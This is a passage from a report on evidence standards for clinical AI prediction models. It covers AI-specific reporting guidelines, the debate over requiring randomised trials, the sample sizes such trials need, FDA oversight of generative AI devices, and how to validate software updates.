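| TRIPOD+AI | Reports on developing or testing a prediction model | Describe the data sources, explain how the test data differ from the development data, and report results for key subgroups |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviews of such studies | Judge whether the participants, data, predictors, outcome and analysis could bias the results or make them unsuitable for the intended use |
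| DECIDE-AI | Reports on early use in live care | Describe the setting, the users, how they used the system, and any errors or harm |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports on randomised trials | State the software version, how staff handled poor or missing inputs, and how they used the output |

These standards could reveal many of the problems in this section. For example, researchers who followed CONSORT-AI would have to explain what happened to rejected eye photographs. But a reporting standard can't make researchers run an external test, and a test can be weak even if it is reported clearly.

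### Should every model need a trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want evidence in three stages. Developers would first test a model on diverse retrospective data, then in a prospective study with at least 500 patients, and after authorisation in a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients, with at least 2,000 of them. The main argument for requiring a trial is that only a trial can show whether using a model helps. Manufacturers also have little reason to pay for one if they can sell the device without it. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the 2025 recall study, called for either requiring human studies first or granting approvals that expire without supporting evidence, in a press release quoted by Optometry Times (2025).

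The main arguments against a universal requirement are cost and delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and AI developers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but trials can be slow and expensive. MASAI began enrolling women in 2021 and published its final results almost five years later. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction in interval cancers, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

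A trial with 2,000 patients would often be too small as well. With two equal groups, it could reliably detect a fall in mortality from 10% to about 6.5%, but detecting a fall to 8% would require around 6,400 patients. A fixed minimum could therefore lead to many expensive but inconclusive trials.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before authorising generative AI devices and rely more on later monitoring, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would give patients earlier access but expose more of them to undetected failures. The change makes sense only if hospitals record enough to find those failures and someone has the authority to withdraw the device.

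It seems more sensible to match the evidence required to the decision the model will inform. A model that sorts images for a radiologist who will read all of them may need only a silent trial and a supervised introduction. If a model decides who goes without a scan, a drug or an intensive-care bed, it needs a randomised trial where one is feasible, because retrospective data are least informative about the effects of changing treatment.

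Software updates are a problem for both sides. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the tested version may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Repeating such a trial for every update would be impractical, but assuming its results apply to every later version would be unsafe, since even retraining with a new random seed can change a model's behaviour.

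The FDA allows manufacturers to describe planned updates and the tests for them in advance. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that, once the agency has authorised such a plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one. A useful test would be to run the old and new versions silently on the same live cases. If they agree on 98% of patients, the update can directly change care for at most 2%, and clinicians can review those cases first. If they disagree about many patients, or mainly about one group, the old trial is no longer good evidence for the new version.
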